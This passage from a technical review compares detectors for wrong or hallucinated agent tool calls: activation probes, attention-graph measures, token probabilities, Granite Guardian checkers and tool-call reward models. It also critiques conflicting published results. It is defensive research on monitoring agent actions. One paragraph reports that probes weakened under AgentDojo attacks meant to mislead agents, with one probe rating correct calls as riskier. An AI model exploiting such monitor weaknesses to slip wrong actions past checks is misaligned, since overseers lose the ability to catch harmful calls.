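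The second grouping is more useful for a developer. One group contained only missing arguments, wrong types and unreadable outputs, which a parser and schema validator can label automatically. The other contained wrong values, unnecessary calls and invented names. The results followed similar trends. A developer might therefore be able to train a probe partly on errors that the validator labels, then use it on wrong values that the validator cannot catch. But the benchmark contains few examples of some error types, so the developer would need to test this on their own tools.

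MICE transferred less well to new tools. Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions of the classifier, each without examples of one tool, and tested each version on the omitted tool. Performance fell to about the level of the recalibrated joint probability, and the differences were not statistically significant. They present this as successful generalisation, and the classifier did keep most of its calibration, but a developer who already had the recalibrated joint probability would have gained nothing from adding the layer comparisons.

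At high risk, the random forest had negative utility on unseen tools for all three models, so running no calls would have been better. This was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the other 49 tools came from the same dataset and used the same format. A developer who adds a refund or payment tool to an agent should therefore collect labelled calls to that tool before trusting the classifier with it. In the original experiment, each tool had 30 training examples.

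Agent tasks with several steps are a harder test. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They tested the probes on different tasks, with and without attacks designed to mislead the agent. The probes had no consistent advantage over token entropy or log-probability, even without attacks. Under one type of attack, one model's probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones.

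These probes used activations from just before the call, so they could not reflect its arguments, while the token scores covered the whole call. The researchers also had only about 1,000 training examples for three models and usually trained a separate probe for each step of a task. A probe with more data and access to the finished call might do better, but the results show that a probe that works on single requests will not necessarily work in longer tasks.

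Wu and colleagues also tried using tool vectors to correct an agent during airline customer-service tasks. The software replaced the model's call whenever the closest tool vector belonged to a different tool and the call's arguments fit that tool. Across five models, the share of tasks completed changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, but with only 20 tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant. On the Berkeley requests, the instruction-tuned models had chosen the right tool more often than the vectors had, so a mismatch was often a poor reason to replace the model's choice.

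Each model usually needs its own probe. Activations differ in length and meaning between models, so Healy and colleagues trained a separate network for each one. When Wu and colleagues applied a vector from Gemma directly to Qwen, the vector never switched the tool. Vectors transferred better between two versions of the same model. Tool vectors from the base version of Gemma 3 4B identified tools in its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, with 78% to 93% of the usual accuracy at the middle layers.

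A probe on a middle layer might therefore lose less accuracy when the model is updated than one on the final layer. On the final layer, vectors from the instruction-tuned version kept only 54% of the usual accuracy when applied to the base version. These tests measured how well the vectors identified tools, not errors. An updated model may also make different mistakes, so the developer would still need newly labelled calls to check the probe and reset its threshold.

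## A direct comparison of detectors, and why published results conflict

The AUROCs in the last two sections come from different models, requests and labels, so they don't show which detector is best. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues compared detectors on the same calls. They used seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 750 to 1,000 calls per model from Glaive, the dataset of recorded conversations that Healy and colleagues used. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on Healy's study. They trained the detectors on 70% of the calls, chose settings on 15% and tested on the remaining 15% (roughly 110 to 150 calls per model).

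The comparison includes the activation probe, token probabilities, agreement among five samples, and detectors based on the model's attention.

### Detecting errors from attention

When a model processes a token, each layer decides how much information to take from the token itself and from each earlier one. These shares are the attention weights, and they add up to 1 for each token. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The method treats the weights as a graph that links the tokens:

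1. Average the weights over the layer's heads. The result is a table **A**, in which *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*.
2. Ignore the direction of each link by computing **W** = (**A** + **A**ᵀ)/2.
3. Compute the graph's Laplacian, **L** = **D** − **W**, where **D** is a diagonal table with the total strength of each token's links.
4. Find the second-smallest eigenvalue of **L**, called the Fiedler value or λ₂. It is zero if the graph consists of two unconnected parts, and it rises as the parts become better connected.

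Suppose three tokens form a chain: the word "refund" in the request, the field name `order_id` and the number 73184. If both links have a strength of 0.5, the Fiedler value, λ₂, is 0.5. If the link between the field name and the number weakens to 0.05, λ₂ falls to 0.07. Noël and colleagues expect hallucinated calls to break up the graph in this way and therefore have lower Fiedler values.

They compute four other measures of the graph in each layer, such as the sum of the eigenvalues and how evenly they are spread. One detector, LMM, uses all five measures from every layer, which gives 80 numbers for a model with 16 layers and 200 for one with 40. It classifies calls with a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other, SpRich, uses a logistic regression on statistics that summarise how each measure changes from layer to layer, such as its average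 and slope. A fast approximation cuts the time to compute the measures from 3.3 seconds to 19 milliseconds per call.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) had already used the largest eigenvalues of such graphs to detect hallucinations in text. When Noël and colleagues applied that method to tool calls from four models, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.90.

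An earlier attempt on Glaive shows why recall alone is misleading. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) used thresholds on attention measures instead of a trained classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single measure from one layer caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls, and the paper calls such measures "near-perfect" detectors. But its precision was 23.6%, only slightly above the 21.7% that flagging every call would give. The threshold flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including 88% of the correct ones, and the measure's AUROC was only 0.54.

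Combinations of measures did much better. The best one, for Mistral 7B, had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 82% of the wrong calls while stopping about 14% of the correct ones. Choosing the measures, layers and threshold requires labelled calls, although Noël describes the method as training-free. With four measures per layer and five measures in each combination, there are millions of possible combinations, so the best one would probably do worse on new calls.

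### The main results

The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Activation probe | LMM | SpRich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 (0.87–0.96) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) | 0.96 (0.92–0.99) | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) | 0.93 (0.89–0.97) | 0.91 (0.85–0.96) |
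| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.92 (0.87–0.97) | 0.43 (0.33–0.54) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.89 (0.83–0.94) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.88 (0.82–0.93) | 0.92 (0.87–0.96) | 0.91 (0.85–0.95) |

The probe does far better here than in the study by Healy and colleagues, where its AUROC was about 0.72 on Qwen-7B. One reason may be that this version uses eight layers instead of only the last.

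The train-test split may also have helped all three detectors. Noël and colleagues say that no prompt template appears in both the training and test calls. But they group calls by the text of the reference call, so two refund calls with different order numbers can end up on opposite sides of the split. A detector could then learn that calls to a certain tool are usually wrong and score well on that tool in the test.

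Length is another possible shortcut. Because each token's weights add up to 1, a longer text spreads them over more links, which changes λ₂ whether or not the call is right. The paper has no baseline that uses only the tool's name or the number of tokens.

### Does the best detector depend on model size?

Noël and colleagues recommend LMM for models with up to 3 billion parameters and for those with 14 billion or more, and SpRich for models with 8 billion. The table gives little support for this rule. LMM had the highest AUROC for only two of the five models for which they recommend it, and the probe had the highest for the other three. The best detector also differed between the two 3-billion-parameter models.

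The differences are small for tests of this size. Apart from SpRich's failure on Phi-4 Mini, all the intervals within each row overlap. Overlap does not prove that two detectors are equally good. Because the detectors scored the same calls, a paired test could detect smaller differences, but the paper reports none. It also includes only one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other features of those two models.

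To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers ran a second test on three Llama models. Each model had about 437 calls, which left about 66 for testing. They limited every detector to eight layers.

| Model | Layers | Probe, main test | Probe, second test | LMM, main test | LMM, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
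| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In the second test, LMM does better on larger models, and the probe does best on every model. In the main test, LMM does worst on the largest of these models. Noël and colleagues attribute LMM's low scores in the second test to the missing layers. But LMM's AUROC fell by 0.35 on the smallest model, which lost half its layers, and by only 0.03 on the largest, which lost three-quarters.

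They attribute the probe's improvement on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.85 to 0.92, to chance variation in a small sample. That is plausible, but the improvement is larger than SpRich's 0.04 lead over the probe on this model in the main test. If so, chance could also explain that lead, on which the rule for 8-billion-parameter models partly depends.

### The failure on Phi-4 Mini

SpRich's AUROC of 0.43 on Phi-4 Mini is no better than guessing. Noël and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share part of the computation of their weights. They argue that heads in the same group have identical or closely correlated weights, which leaves the graph with too little structure. They conclude that SpRich fails on models with this design.

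Yet they also state that all three of their Llama models use grouped-query attention, with the same number of groups as Phi-4 Mini. SpRich had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90 on those models in the main test. The advice is also contradictory for Llama-3.1-8B, because the rule about size selects SpRich and the rule about attention excludes it.

The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Heads in a group share their keys and values, but each has its own query, so their attention weights generally differ. LMM had an AUROC of 0.92 on Phi-4 Mini using the same five measures, so the measures do contain information about errors. The problem must arise when SpRich summarises them, either because the summary discards information that matters on this model or because the software has a bug. Running SpRich on several more models with and without grouped-query attention would test the explanation.

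### Combining detectors

Noël and colleagues combined the attention and activation scores, which should improve detection if the two reveal different errors. They took a weighted average, *s* = α·*s*(attention) + (1 − α)·*s*(activations), and chose α on the validation calls. The combination's AUROC was between 0.020 lower and 0.004 higher than that of the best single detector. For the five smaller models, α was at most 0.10, so the combined score was almost the same as the probe's.

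They conclude that merging never helps because the two detectors find the same errors, but another of their results is evidence against this. Of all the wrong calls in the test, LMM caught 14% to 31% that the probe missed, while the probe caught 0% to 7% that LMM missed. Some of this difference may be because LMM flagged more calls, which would also raise its false alarms.

They also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on both sets of features together, again without a clear gain. The activations provide about 100,000 features per call, and the attention measures provide a few hundred at most. According to the appendix, they trained only on the validation calls, at most 150 per model. That is far too few to learn how to weigh so many features, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a combination could achieve with more data.

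### Transfer to the Berkeley requests

Noël and colleagues also tested three models on 500 of the harder Berkeley requests.

| Model | Activation probe | LMM | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.90 (0.75–1.00) | 0.89 (0.76–0.99) | 0.90 (0.76–1.00) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.80 (0.63–0.95) | 0.74 (0.57–0.90) | 0.84 (0.69–0.95) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 (0.54–0.83) | 0.84 (0.72–0.94) | 0.84 (0.72–0.94) |

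The probe falls from 0.85 to 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B, while LMM falls by only 0.03. On Qwen-2.5-3B, LMM falls more than the probe. The combination has the highest AUROC there, contrary to the claim that merging never helps. The intervals overlap in every row.

The paper presents this as evidence that detectors trained on single calls work unchanged on requests that need two to four calls, but the selection includes a Berkeley category in which the model chooses among several functions and makes only one call. The intervals are about two to four times as wide as in the main test, which is surprising for 500 requests. Either very few calls were wrong, or the test used only a 15% share, about 75 requests. If it used the smaller share, the researchers may have retrained the detectors on the other Berkeley requests, in which case the test would not measure transfer.

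### Conflicting results for token probabilities and sampling

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* reports in its conference abstract that token probabilities and five-sample agreement had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62 across seven models. These results conflict with those of Ye and colleagues on the Berkeley requests and of Healy and colleagues on Glaive.

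The full paper gives these results for only five models, and only three of them fall within the range. The table shows the AUROCs when higher uncertainty counts as higher risk, which is how a developer would normally use the scores.

| Study | Requests | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Berkeley | 0.76 | 0.74, ten samples |
| Noël and colleagues | Glaive | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.51 on four models and 0.18 on one, five samples |
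| Healy and colleagues | Glaive | none reported | about 0.72 to 0.90, three samples |

The AUROC in the last row is converted from recall. Healy and colleagues report that agreement caught 44% to 79% of wrong calls with almost no false alarms. A yes-or-no flag with no false alarms has an AUROC of (1 + recall)/2.

Model size cannot explain the gap between the first two rows, because Ye and colleagues also tested small models, including a 3-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5 family. Some of the other possible causes can be checked in the papers.

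#### How the researchers obtained the probabilities

For Gemma 4 2B and Phi-4, Noël and colleagues used teacher forcing instead of recording token probabilities during generation. In teacher forcing, the software gives the model a finished text and reads off the probability of each token. This makes little difference if the text is the model's own call, but if it is the reference call, the score measures how likely the model was to write the right answer, which no live system could compute. The paper does not specify which text they used, or whether they added or averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, adding gave 0.76 and averaging gave 0.71, a difference too small to explain the conflict on its own.

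Noël's earlier paper contains stronger evidence of a problem. It reports AUROCs for two scores, the average log-probability of a call's tokens and their perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−average log-probability), so it ranks the calls in the reverse order. The two AUROCs must therefore add up to 1, or be equal if one score's sign is flipped.

| Model and requests | Perplexity | Average log-probability |
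|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, general | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general | 0.28 | 0.49 |

None of these pairs meets that condition, so the two columns must come from different tokens or different calls, or at least one is wrong. The perplexity results for Mistral and Llama are fairly close to those of Ye and colleagues, while the log-probability results resemble the near-chance figures in the later paper. Both papers refer to the same code repository. If the later paper used the same calculation that produced these log-probability results, a software error could explain much of the conflict over token probabilities.

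#### Reversed scores

On Gemma 4 2B, the five samples usually agreed more when the call was wrong than when it was right, giving an AUROC of 0.18, far from the 0.5 expected by chance. Noël and colleagues reversed the score and reported 0.82. They also reversed the token probability score for Phi-4, which raised its AUROC from 0.35 to 0.65. A developer could do the same, but would first need labelled calls to show that the usual direction was wrong for that model.

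They suggest that the model commits confidently to wrong calls. This could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but it is less clear why correct calls would be so much less consistent than wrong ones. Another possible explanation is how the software handles failed outputs. The labels mark as hallucinated any reply that the parser cannot read, including a prose answer with no tool call. If all five samples lack a readable call, a program that compares the parsed results may find five identical blanks and record complete agreement. Enough of these cases would reverse the score. Removing unreadable outputs and recomputing the AUROC would show whether this happened.

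#### Temperature

On the other four models, agreement scored between 0.500 and 0.512. Ties count as half, so scores this close to 0.5 would be expected if all five samples were nearly always identical. According to the appendix, the researchers used temperature 0 when they recorded activations, but the paper gives no temperature for the five samples. At temperature 0, they would all match. Noël's earlier paper used 0.3, which allows only slightly more variation. If a model gives one value 90% probability and another 10%, the less likely value appears in at least one of five samples 41% of the time at temperature 1, but only 0.3% of the time at temperature 0.3.

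Ye and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. On all answerable requests, reducing the temperature to 0.5 lowered semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.05, and using five samples instead of ten lowered it by 0.03. Together these changes would reduce their result to about 0.66. A much lower temperature could explain the rest of the difference.

#### Labels and accepted alternatives

All these studies compare calls with reference answers, but it is hard to judge when a call is valid. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, give this as one of two reasons why no standard benchmark existed before theirs. On Glaive, Noël and colleagues ignore differences in capitalization and tiny numerical differences, but neither they nor Healy and colleagues describe a list of acceptable alternative answers.

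Labelling harmless alternatives as errors moves the AUROC of an untrained score towards 0.5. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.76 for real errors, and harmless alternatives have the same scores as correct calls. The AUROC falls to 0.62 if 54% of the labelled errors are harmless. It falls to 0.51 only if 96% are, so mislabelling is unlikely to be the only cause of an AUROC that low.

This explanation does fit the large gap in the results between token probabilities and trained detectors. Suppose the recorded conversations always give "other" as the reason for a refund, and the model always writes "customer_request". The model is confident and consistent, so neither token probabilities nor sampling flags the call. A trained detector can learn that calls to `issue_refund` count as wrong, and score very well without detecting any harmful calls.

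#### Types of error and error rates

Ye and colleagues found that including unreadable outputs barely changed the ranking of the methods. Token probabilities may do worse on plausible wrong values than on the Berkeley errors that a schema validator would catch. Noël and colleagues do not break their errors down by type, so readers cannot compare the two mixtures from the paper. They included unreadable outputs, which may also have made the task easier for the probe. The probe looks for a function name, arguments and a closing bracket, and a reply without a call has none of these.

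The base rate of wrong calls does not directly affect AUROC, but large differences in that rate between studies suggest that they are measuring different things. Noël found that 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's general calls on Glaive were wrong, as were 61% of its finance calls. Healy and colleagues report 43% for the same model on a mixture of subjects, although their sampling results imply only about 24%.

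#### Precision that is too high

The sampling results of Healy and colleagues are suspicious for another reason. Their precision is 0.99 to 1.00, so almost no correct call had a second or third sample that differed from it. This is unlikely if the samples vary enough to reveal most of the errors.

The labelling rule alone could produce this result. If the researchers counted a request as hallucinated when any of its three samples differed from the reference, then any request whose samples disagreed would count as hallucinated, because two different calls cannot both match the same reference. Precision would always be 1.0, and recall would fall below 1.0 only if the model made the same mistake in all three samples. The paper doesn't describe the rule in enough detail to tell whether this happened, and it doesn't give the temperature.

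#### Prompts and released code

The prompts could also affect the results. Healy and colleagues ran the models inside specialised agents built with the Strands framework, while Noël and colleagues extracted requests directly from the dataset. Neither paper prints the full prompts, so readers cannot judge their effect from the text. In their appendix, Noël and colleagues describe released software that saves attention measures and activations for every call, and they name a command for reproducing the token-probability and sampling results. They do not list token probabilities or the five samples among the saved data, so anyone checking those results would probably have to generate the calls again.

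### An experiment that would settle the conflict

A decisive test would run the same software on both datasets. Qwen2.5-3B is a good model to use because it appears in the studies by Ye and colleagues and by Noël and colleagues. Testing Llama-3.1-8B would allow a comparison with the results of Healy and colleagues. For each request, the researchers would save the prompt, the call the model wrote at temperature 0, each token's probability as it was generated, and ten samples at each of several temperatures.

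They would then label every call in three ways: exact match with the reference, the more careful Berkeley checker, and judgments by people who cannot see the detectors' scores about whether the call would do what the user asked. Unreadable outputs and errors that a schema validator catches would go into separate groups. They would fix the direction of every score in advance. To prevent shortcuts, they would test the trained detectors on tools absent from the training data and require them to beat baselines that use only the tool's name and the length of the call.

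About 300 wrong and 1,200 correct test calls per model and dataset would measure an AUROC of 0.76 to within roughly 0.03. Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If the software was at fault, token probabilities will score about 0.75 on Glaive even with the original labels.
- If harmless alternatives are responsible, the scores will rise only when people judge the calls, and the trained detectors will lose part of their lead.
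- If low temperature made the samples identical, agreement will improve at temperature 1 while token probabilities stay the same.
- If the type of error matters most, token probabilities will do worse on both datasets once the errors that a validator catches are gone.

The last result would matter most to a developer who already validates calls, because it would mean the 0.76 on the Berkeley requests overstates what token probabilities can add to validation.

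## Tests of a second model as checker

A detector must interpret both the request and the tool call to judge whether a well-formed call fits the request. An obvious way to do this is to ask another language model. This works even with closed models, but it adds a model call before the tool runs.

### What a checker receives and returns

A typical checker prompt contains the user's request, the earlier messages and tool results, the definitions of the available tools, the proposed call and instructions for judging it. If any of these is left out, the checker cannot recognise some errors. Without the earlier tool results, for example, it cannot tell whether the agent looked up an order number or invented it.

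The checker may return a yes-or-no verdict, a score, a reason or a corrected call. A corrected call needs checking too, because the checker can invent an order number just as the agent did.

A yes-or-no verdict also provides a score. Before the checker writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible token. If "yes" means that the call is wrong, the risk score is

*s* = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)).

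If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, had people label the texts for which the confidence scores for "yes" and "no" were closest. A developer with little money for labelling could choose tool calls in the same way.

If a service hides token probabilities, the developer can ask the checker to write a score instead. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) gives its checker a scale on which 1.0 is an ideal next action, 0.5 is redundant but harmless, and 0.0 is clearly harmful or very unlikely to succeed. This scale measures usefulness, so a score of 0.3 does not mean the call has a 70% chance of being wrong. A developer would need labelled calls to convert the score into a probability.

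### Asking where each argument came from

For the refund call, the developer could tell the checker to list every argument, quote the message or tool result that supplied its value, and flag the call if any value has no source. A good checker would produce something like this:

| Argument | Value | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | 73184 | None. The user gave no number and the agent looked up no orders. | Unsupported |
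| `reason` | customer_request | The user asked for the refund. | Supported |

The application would hold back the refund and return the first row to the agent, which could then look up Monday's order.

Ordinary code can check part of this answer by searching the conversation for each quotation, which would expose a source that the checker made up. But code cannot require every value to appear in the conversation, because some correct values do not. The value `customer_request` correctly describes what the user wants but does not appear there, and neither does a full date if the user writes "Monday" and the tool requires a year, month and day.

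A value can also be wrong even when it has a source. Suppose the agent did look up the user's orders, and 73184 is the one she placed on Wednesday. The checker would find the number in the tool result, so the prompt must also tell it to verify that the number belongs to the order the user meant.

### Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is a family of models that IBM trains to judge the inputs and outputs of other models. The 2024 paper covered harmful text and answers unsupported by retrieved documents, but not tool calls. IBM later added "function calling hallucination", which it defines as syntax or semantic errors in a call, given the request and the available tools.

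IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes the version released in April 2026, which has 8 billion parameters. The developer supplies the conversation and the tool definitions, then adds a final message with three parts:

1. An instruction either to reason first or to answer immediately.
2. The criterion to apply, such as IBM's definition of a hallucinated call.
3. An instruction to answer "yes" if the assistant's last message meets the criterion and "no" otherwise.

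"Yes" therefore means that the call is bad. Mozilla.ai's software reverses the answer, so a "yes" from the model marks the call as not valid, according to *GraniteGuardian*, a page in the company's developer documentation.

IBM's example is a request for the first 15 comments on a video. The agent passes the video's number as `video_id`, but the tool's argument is named `aweme_id`. The checker flags the call, although schema validation would have rejected it without a second model.

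The built-in criterion also covers wrong values but describes them as values that conflict with the tool definitions or the request. The invented order number conflicts with neither, since it has five digits and the user never gave another number. A developer could write a stricter criterion, such as "the call contains a value that no message or tool result supports". Version 4.1 accepts custom criteria, but IBM Research warns that they require testing.

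On a benchmark of labelled calls, version 4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 when it answered immediately and 0.78 when it reasoned first. Version 3.3 scored 0.74 and 0.71. Version 3.1, which did not offer reasoning, scored 0.64. Reasoning takes longer and did not improve the verdicts of either version that used it.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct calls that pass. Very different detectors can score 0.79. The table shows three such detectors applied to the earlier example of 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrong, where a wrong payment loses 500 dollars and blocking a correct one costs 5 dollars.

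| Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Loss if the application blocks flagged payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 61% | $10,095 |
| 79% | 21% | 17% | $6,248 |
| 98% | 40% | 11% | $2,400 |

Blocking every payment would lose 4,750 dollars, so only the detector in the last row is worth using here. It has the lowest precision, but it misses just one wrong payment. To use Granite Guardian this way, a developer would have to measure its recall and false alarms separately, and could then try to raise recall by flagging calls at a lower probability of "yes".

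IBM Research recommends the main Granite Guardian models for uses where moderate cost and latency are acceptable, such as monitoring and spot checks. Latency matters more when every tool call is checked before it runs, because the agent has to wait for each verdict.

### Judges and reward models

These scores come from FC-RewardBench, a benchmark that Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues built at IBM from single-turn requests on the Berkeley leaderboard (*ToolRM*, 2025). It contains 1,500 requests, each with its reference call and a wrong call written by one of 25 models.

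| Error in the wrong call | Requests |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 |
| Missing optional argument | 78 |
| Missing required argument | 45 |
| Wrong type | 43 |
| Undeclared argument | 21 |
| Unreadable output | 15 |

A parser and schema validator would catch the errors in the last four rows, which make up only 8% of the total, and any function names that don't exist. Catching most of the rest requires judging meaning. In one example, the wrong call sets the number of players in a game to 5 instead of 6. The benchmark therefore tests what a checker can add to validation better than a set of mostly type errors would.

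Agarwal and colleagues gave six large language models, with 70 to 685 billion parameters, both calls for each request and asked them to pick the correct one. All six were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is easier than checking a live call, because the judge can compare the two calls and find that they differ in the number of players, 5 or 6, while a live checker has only the call with 5.

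A reward model instead assigns a number, *r*, to a single call. Its training data consists of pairs, and the model learns to give the correct call the higher score. It treats the probability that call A is better than call B as

*P*(A better than B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the two calls score 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. This is a problem for a developer who wants a single threshold for all requests. Suppose the correct and wrong calls score 5 and 4 for one request, and 1 and 0 for another. The reward model scores the correct call higher both times, but any threshold that stops the wrong call with a score of 4 also stops the correct call with a score of 1.

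Agarwal and colleagues add a term to the training objective meant to centre the scores on zero. This should make scores for different requests easier to compare, but the benchmark tests only choices between two calls for the same request.

Researchers trained reward models with about 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 180,000 examples of wrong calls from 11 models. They replaced function and argument names with random strings so that the models producing the calls could not rely on memorised answers. The two larger reward models beat every judge on FC-RewardBench, and the smallest beat the judge with 120 billion parameters. Most reward models trained on human preferences for ordinary text did worse than the judges. Training on bad tool calls therefore seems to matter more than size, although the benchmark's errors and the training errors both come from openly available models and may be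 similar.

*ToolRM* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, argues for a harder benchmark. It takes multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and collects wrong calls from seven strong models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Strong models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so their errors are closer to those a checker would see from a capable agent.

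Agarwal and colleagues also had their reward models choose among 32 calls that an agent wrote for the same request. The table compares the largest reward model's choices with the agent's most probable output.

| Agent | Single-turn "live" requests, alone | With reward model | Multi-turn tasks, alone | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 84% | 38% | 40% |
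| xLAM-2-8B | 68% | 72% | 67% | 62% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 75% | 77% | 65% | 63% |

On single-turn requests, the reward model removed about 30% of the smallest agent's errors but only 8% of the two largest agents' errors. The larger agents may have repeated the same error in all 32 candidate calls, leaving no correct call to choose, or the reward model may have failed to select the correct one.

In the paper's Berkeley results, all four xLAM agents, which are specialised for tool use, became less accurate on multi-turn tasks when a reward model could override their calls. The reward model can evidently break correct calls as well as fix wrong ones, even though almost half of its training examples came from multi-turn conversations.

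### Judging before the tool has run

A checker that runs before a tool call cannot see what the call will do. This matters especially for coding agents, because whether a command is right often depends on the current files. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 1,931 of 4,398 recorded coding runs (44%). The share was 47% among failed runs and 32% among successful ones. The paper suggests that agents often fail to base their calls on the actual state of the files. A checker that reads only the same conversation may accept the agent's false assumptions about that state.

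Zou and colleagues compare checkers with and without the tool's output on one decision from a coding task. A program treated some web addresses for Mercurial, a version control system, as if they belonged to Git, another such system. The agent could rewrite the function that handled these addresses at once or first run a harmless test to confirm the reported problem. The researchers considered the test the right choice because existing code relied on how the function handled other addresses.

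| Checker | Saw the tool outputs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | A fix for the reported addresses |
| Basic | Yes | A fix that handled errors better but would break some GitHub addresses |
| With a checklist | Yes | The harmless test |

Giving the checker the output changed its choice, but the new choice was still wrong. It chose correctly only when it also had to list what the change must preserve and score each option against that list. One decision cannot show how much accuracy a checker generally loses without the output, or how much the checklist contributed.

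Judging tool use is difficult even with the output. *Toolcompass* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol classify calls as directly useful, useful exploration or unproductive after seeing the tool's immediate response. It agreed with reviewed human labels on 86% of 200 calls. Raw agreement among the three annotators was 82% before they discussed their differences. The categories concern usefulness rather than hallucination, but the figures suggest that some disagreement would remain even if a checker could see the result.

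Zou and colleagues try to teach a checker to predict the output. Their training data comes from 500 successful coding runs:

1. At each step, several models propose alternative actions.
2. Software runs each alternative from the same starting state and records the result.
3. GPT-5.6 sees the actions and their results, predicts how each action will affect the task and scores it.
4. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, learns to reproduce these judgements from the conversation and the action alone.

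In use, the small model scores every action the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the agent generates alternatives, the small model scores those too, and the software runs the highest-scoring action.

The simplest version of training on tool outputs made the small model trigger comparisons of alternatives less often, at 0.45% of steps instead of 12.6%. The model solved 76.9% of 500 software tasks both with and without this training.

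For some tools, the application can safely give the checker more information. Before a refund, for example, it could look up the order's owner and date without changing anything. This lookup would help the checker notice that 73184 is Wednesday's order, but it would not show the result of the refund.

### Errors that the agent and checker share

A benchmark can overstate how many of an agent's errors a checker will catch if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 20% of wrong calls on a benchmark, and an agent gets ten calls wrong. Five of those errors arise because both models take "my last order" to mean the last one delivered, when the user means the last one placed. The checker approves those five and misses 20% of the other five, so it misses six in all, rather than the two expected from the benchmark.

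FC-RewardBench mixes the errors of 25 models, so a single accuracy figure cannot show whether a checker misses more errors from its own model family. Calculating the checker's recall separately for each model's errors would show this. The comparison would have to use similar kinds of errors, since some models make more obvious mistakes than others.

The available evidence is less direct. When Ye and colleagues asked models about their own calls, the answers distinguished right calls from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Zou and colleagues tested self-checking in two coding agents, where the agent's model proposed three actions at every step and then judged which one to run. The table compares self-checking with checking by a small model from another family and by the best version of their trained checker. Costs are relative to the same agent without a checker.

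| Checker | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model, every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Untrained small model, every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Trained small model, selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Self-checking at every step cost more than three times as much and brought no real gain. This could be because a model checking its own work misses the same errors it makes. But the small model from another family also brought little or no gain when it compared alternatives at every step, so the problem may be comparing actions too often.

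A further test with MiniMax-M2.7 supports that explanation. On 202 tasks with less predictable outcomes, the agent solved 68.5% without a checker. The agent solved 73.3% when the trained small model selected about 5% of steps and MiniMax-M2.7 chose among its own alternatives at those steps. A model can therefore sometimes improve on its own first proposal. When the small model also made the choice, the agent solved 72.0%. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the test does not show that a stronger checker is better.

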